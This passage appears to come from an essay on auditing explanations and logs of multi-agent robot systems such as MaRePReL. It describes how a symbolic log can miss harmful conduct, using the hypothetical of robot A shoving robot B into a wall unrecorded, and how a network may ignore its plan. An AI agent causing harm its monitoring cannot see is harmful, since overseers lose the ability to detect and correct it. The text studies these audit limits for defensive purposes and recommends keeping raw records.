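An auditor can test whether the plan explains A's crossing by changing the plan in a simulator and keeping everything else the same. If A still drives east when its step is "hold position", the plan does not explain the crossing. This test matters most for a network that receives the plan only as an extra input, since the network may have learned to ignore the plan. In MaRePReL the plan selects which network acts, so changing the step changes the behaviour unless both networks would do the same thing. The plan still explains only why A's crossing network was running, not why that network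 chose a particular route or speed.

A log can also be complete and correct and still omit the conduct that matters. At move 8, the log records that A moves out of the doorway. Suppose A did so by shoving B into a wall. Both robots were in the east room before and after the shove, so the shove changed none of the model's facts, and the model has no fact for contact. Better labels would not fix this omission, because every label was already correct.

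The explanations of Boggess and colleagues have the same limit, because people choose the facts from which the software builds them. If nobody includes a fact for contact, no answer to a question about the team will mention contact.

As a precaution, the team should keep the raw record (positions, sensor readings, motor forces, and the version of each network) as well as the symbolic log. If someone reports a damaged robot a month later, the auditor can define "contact" then and search the earlier runs for it, which would be impossible with only the symbolic log.
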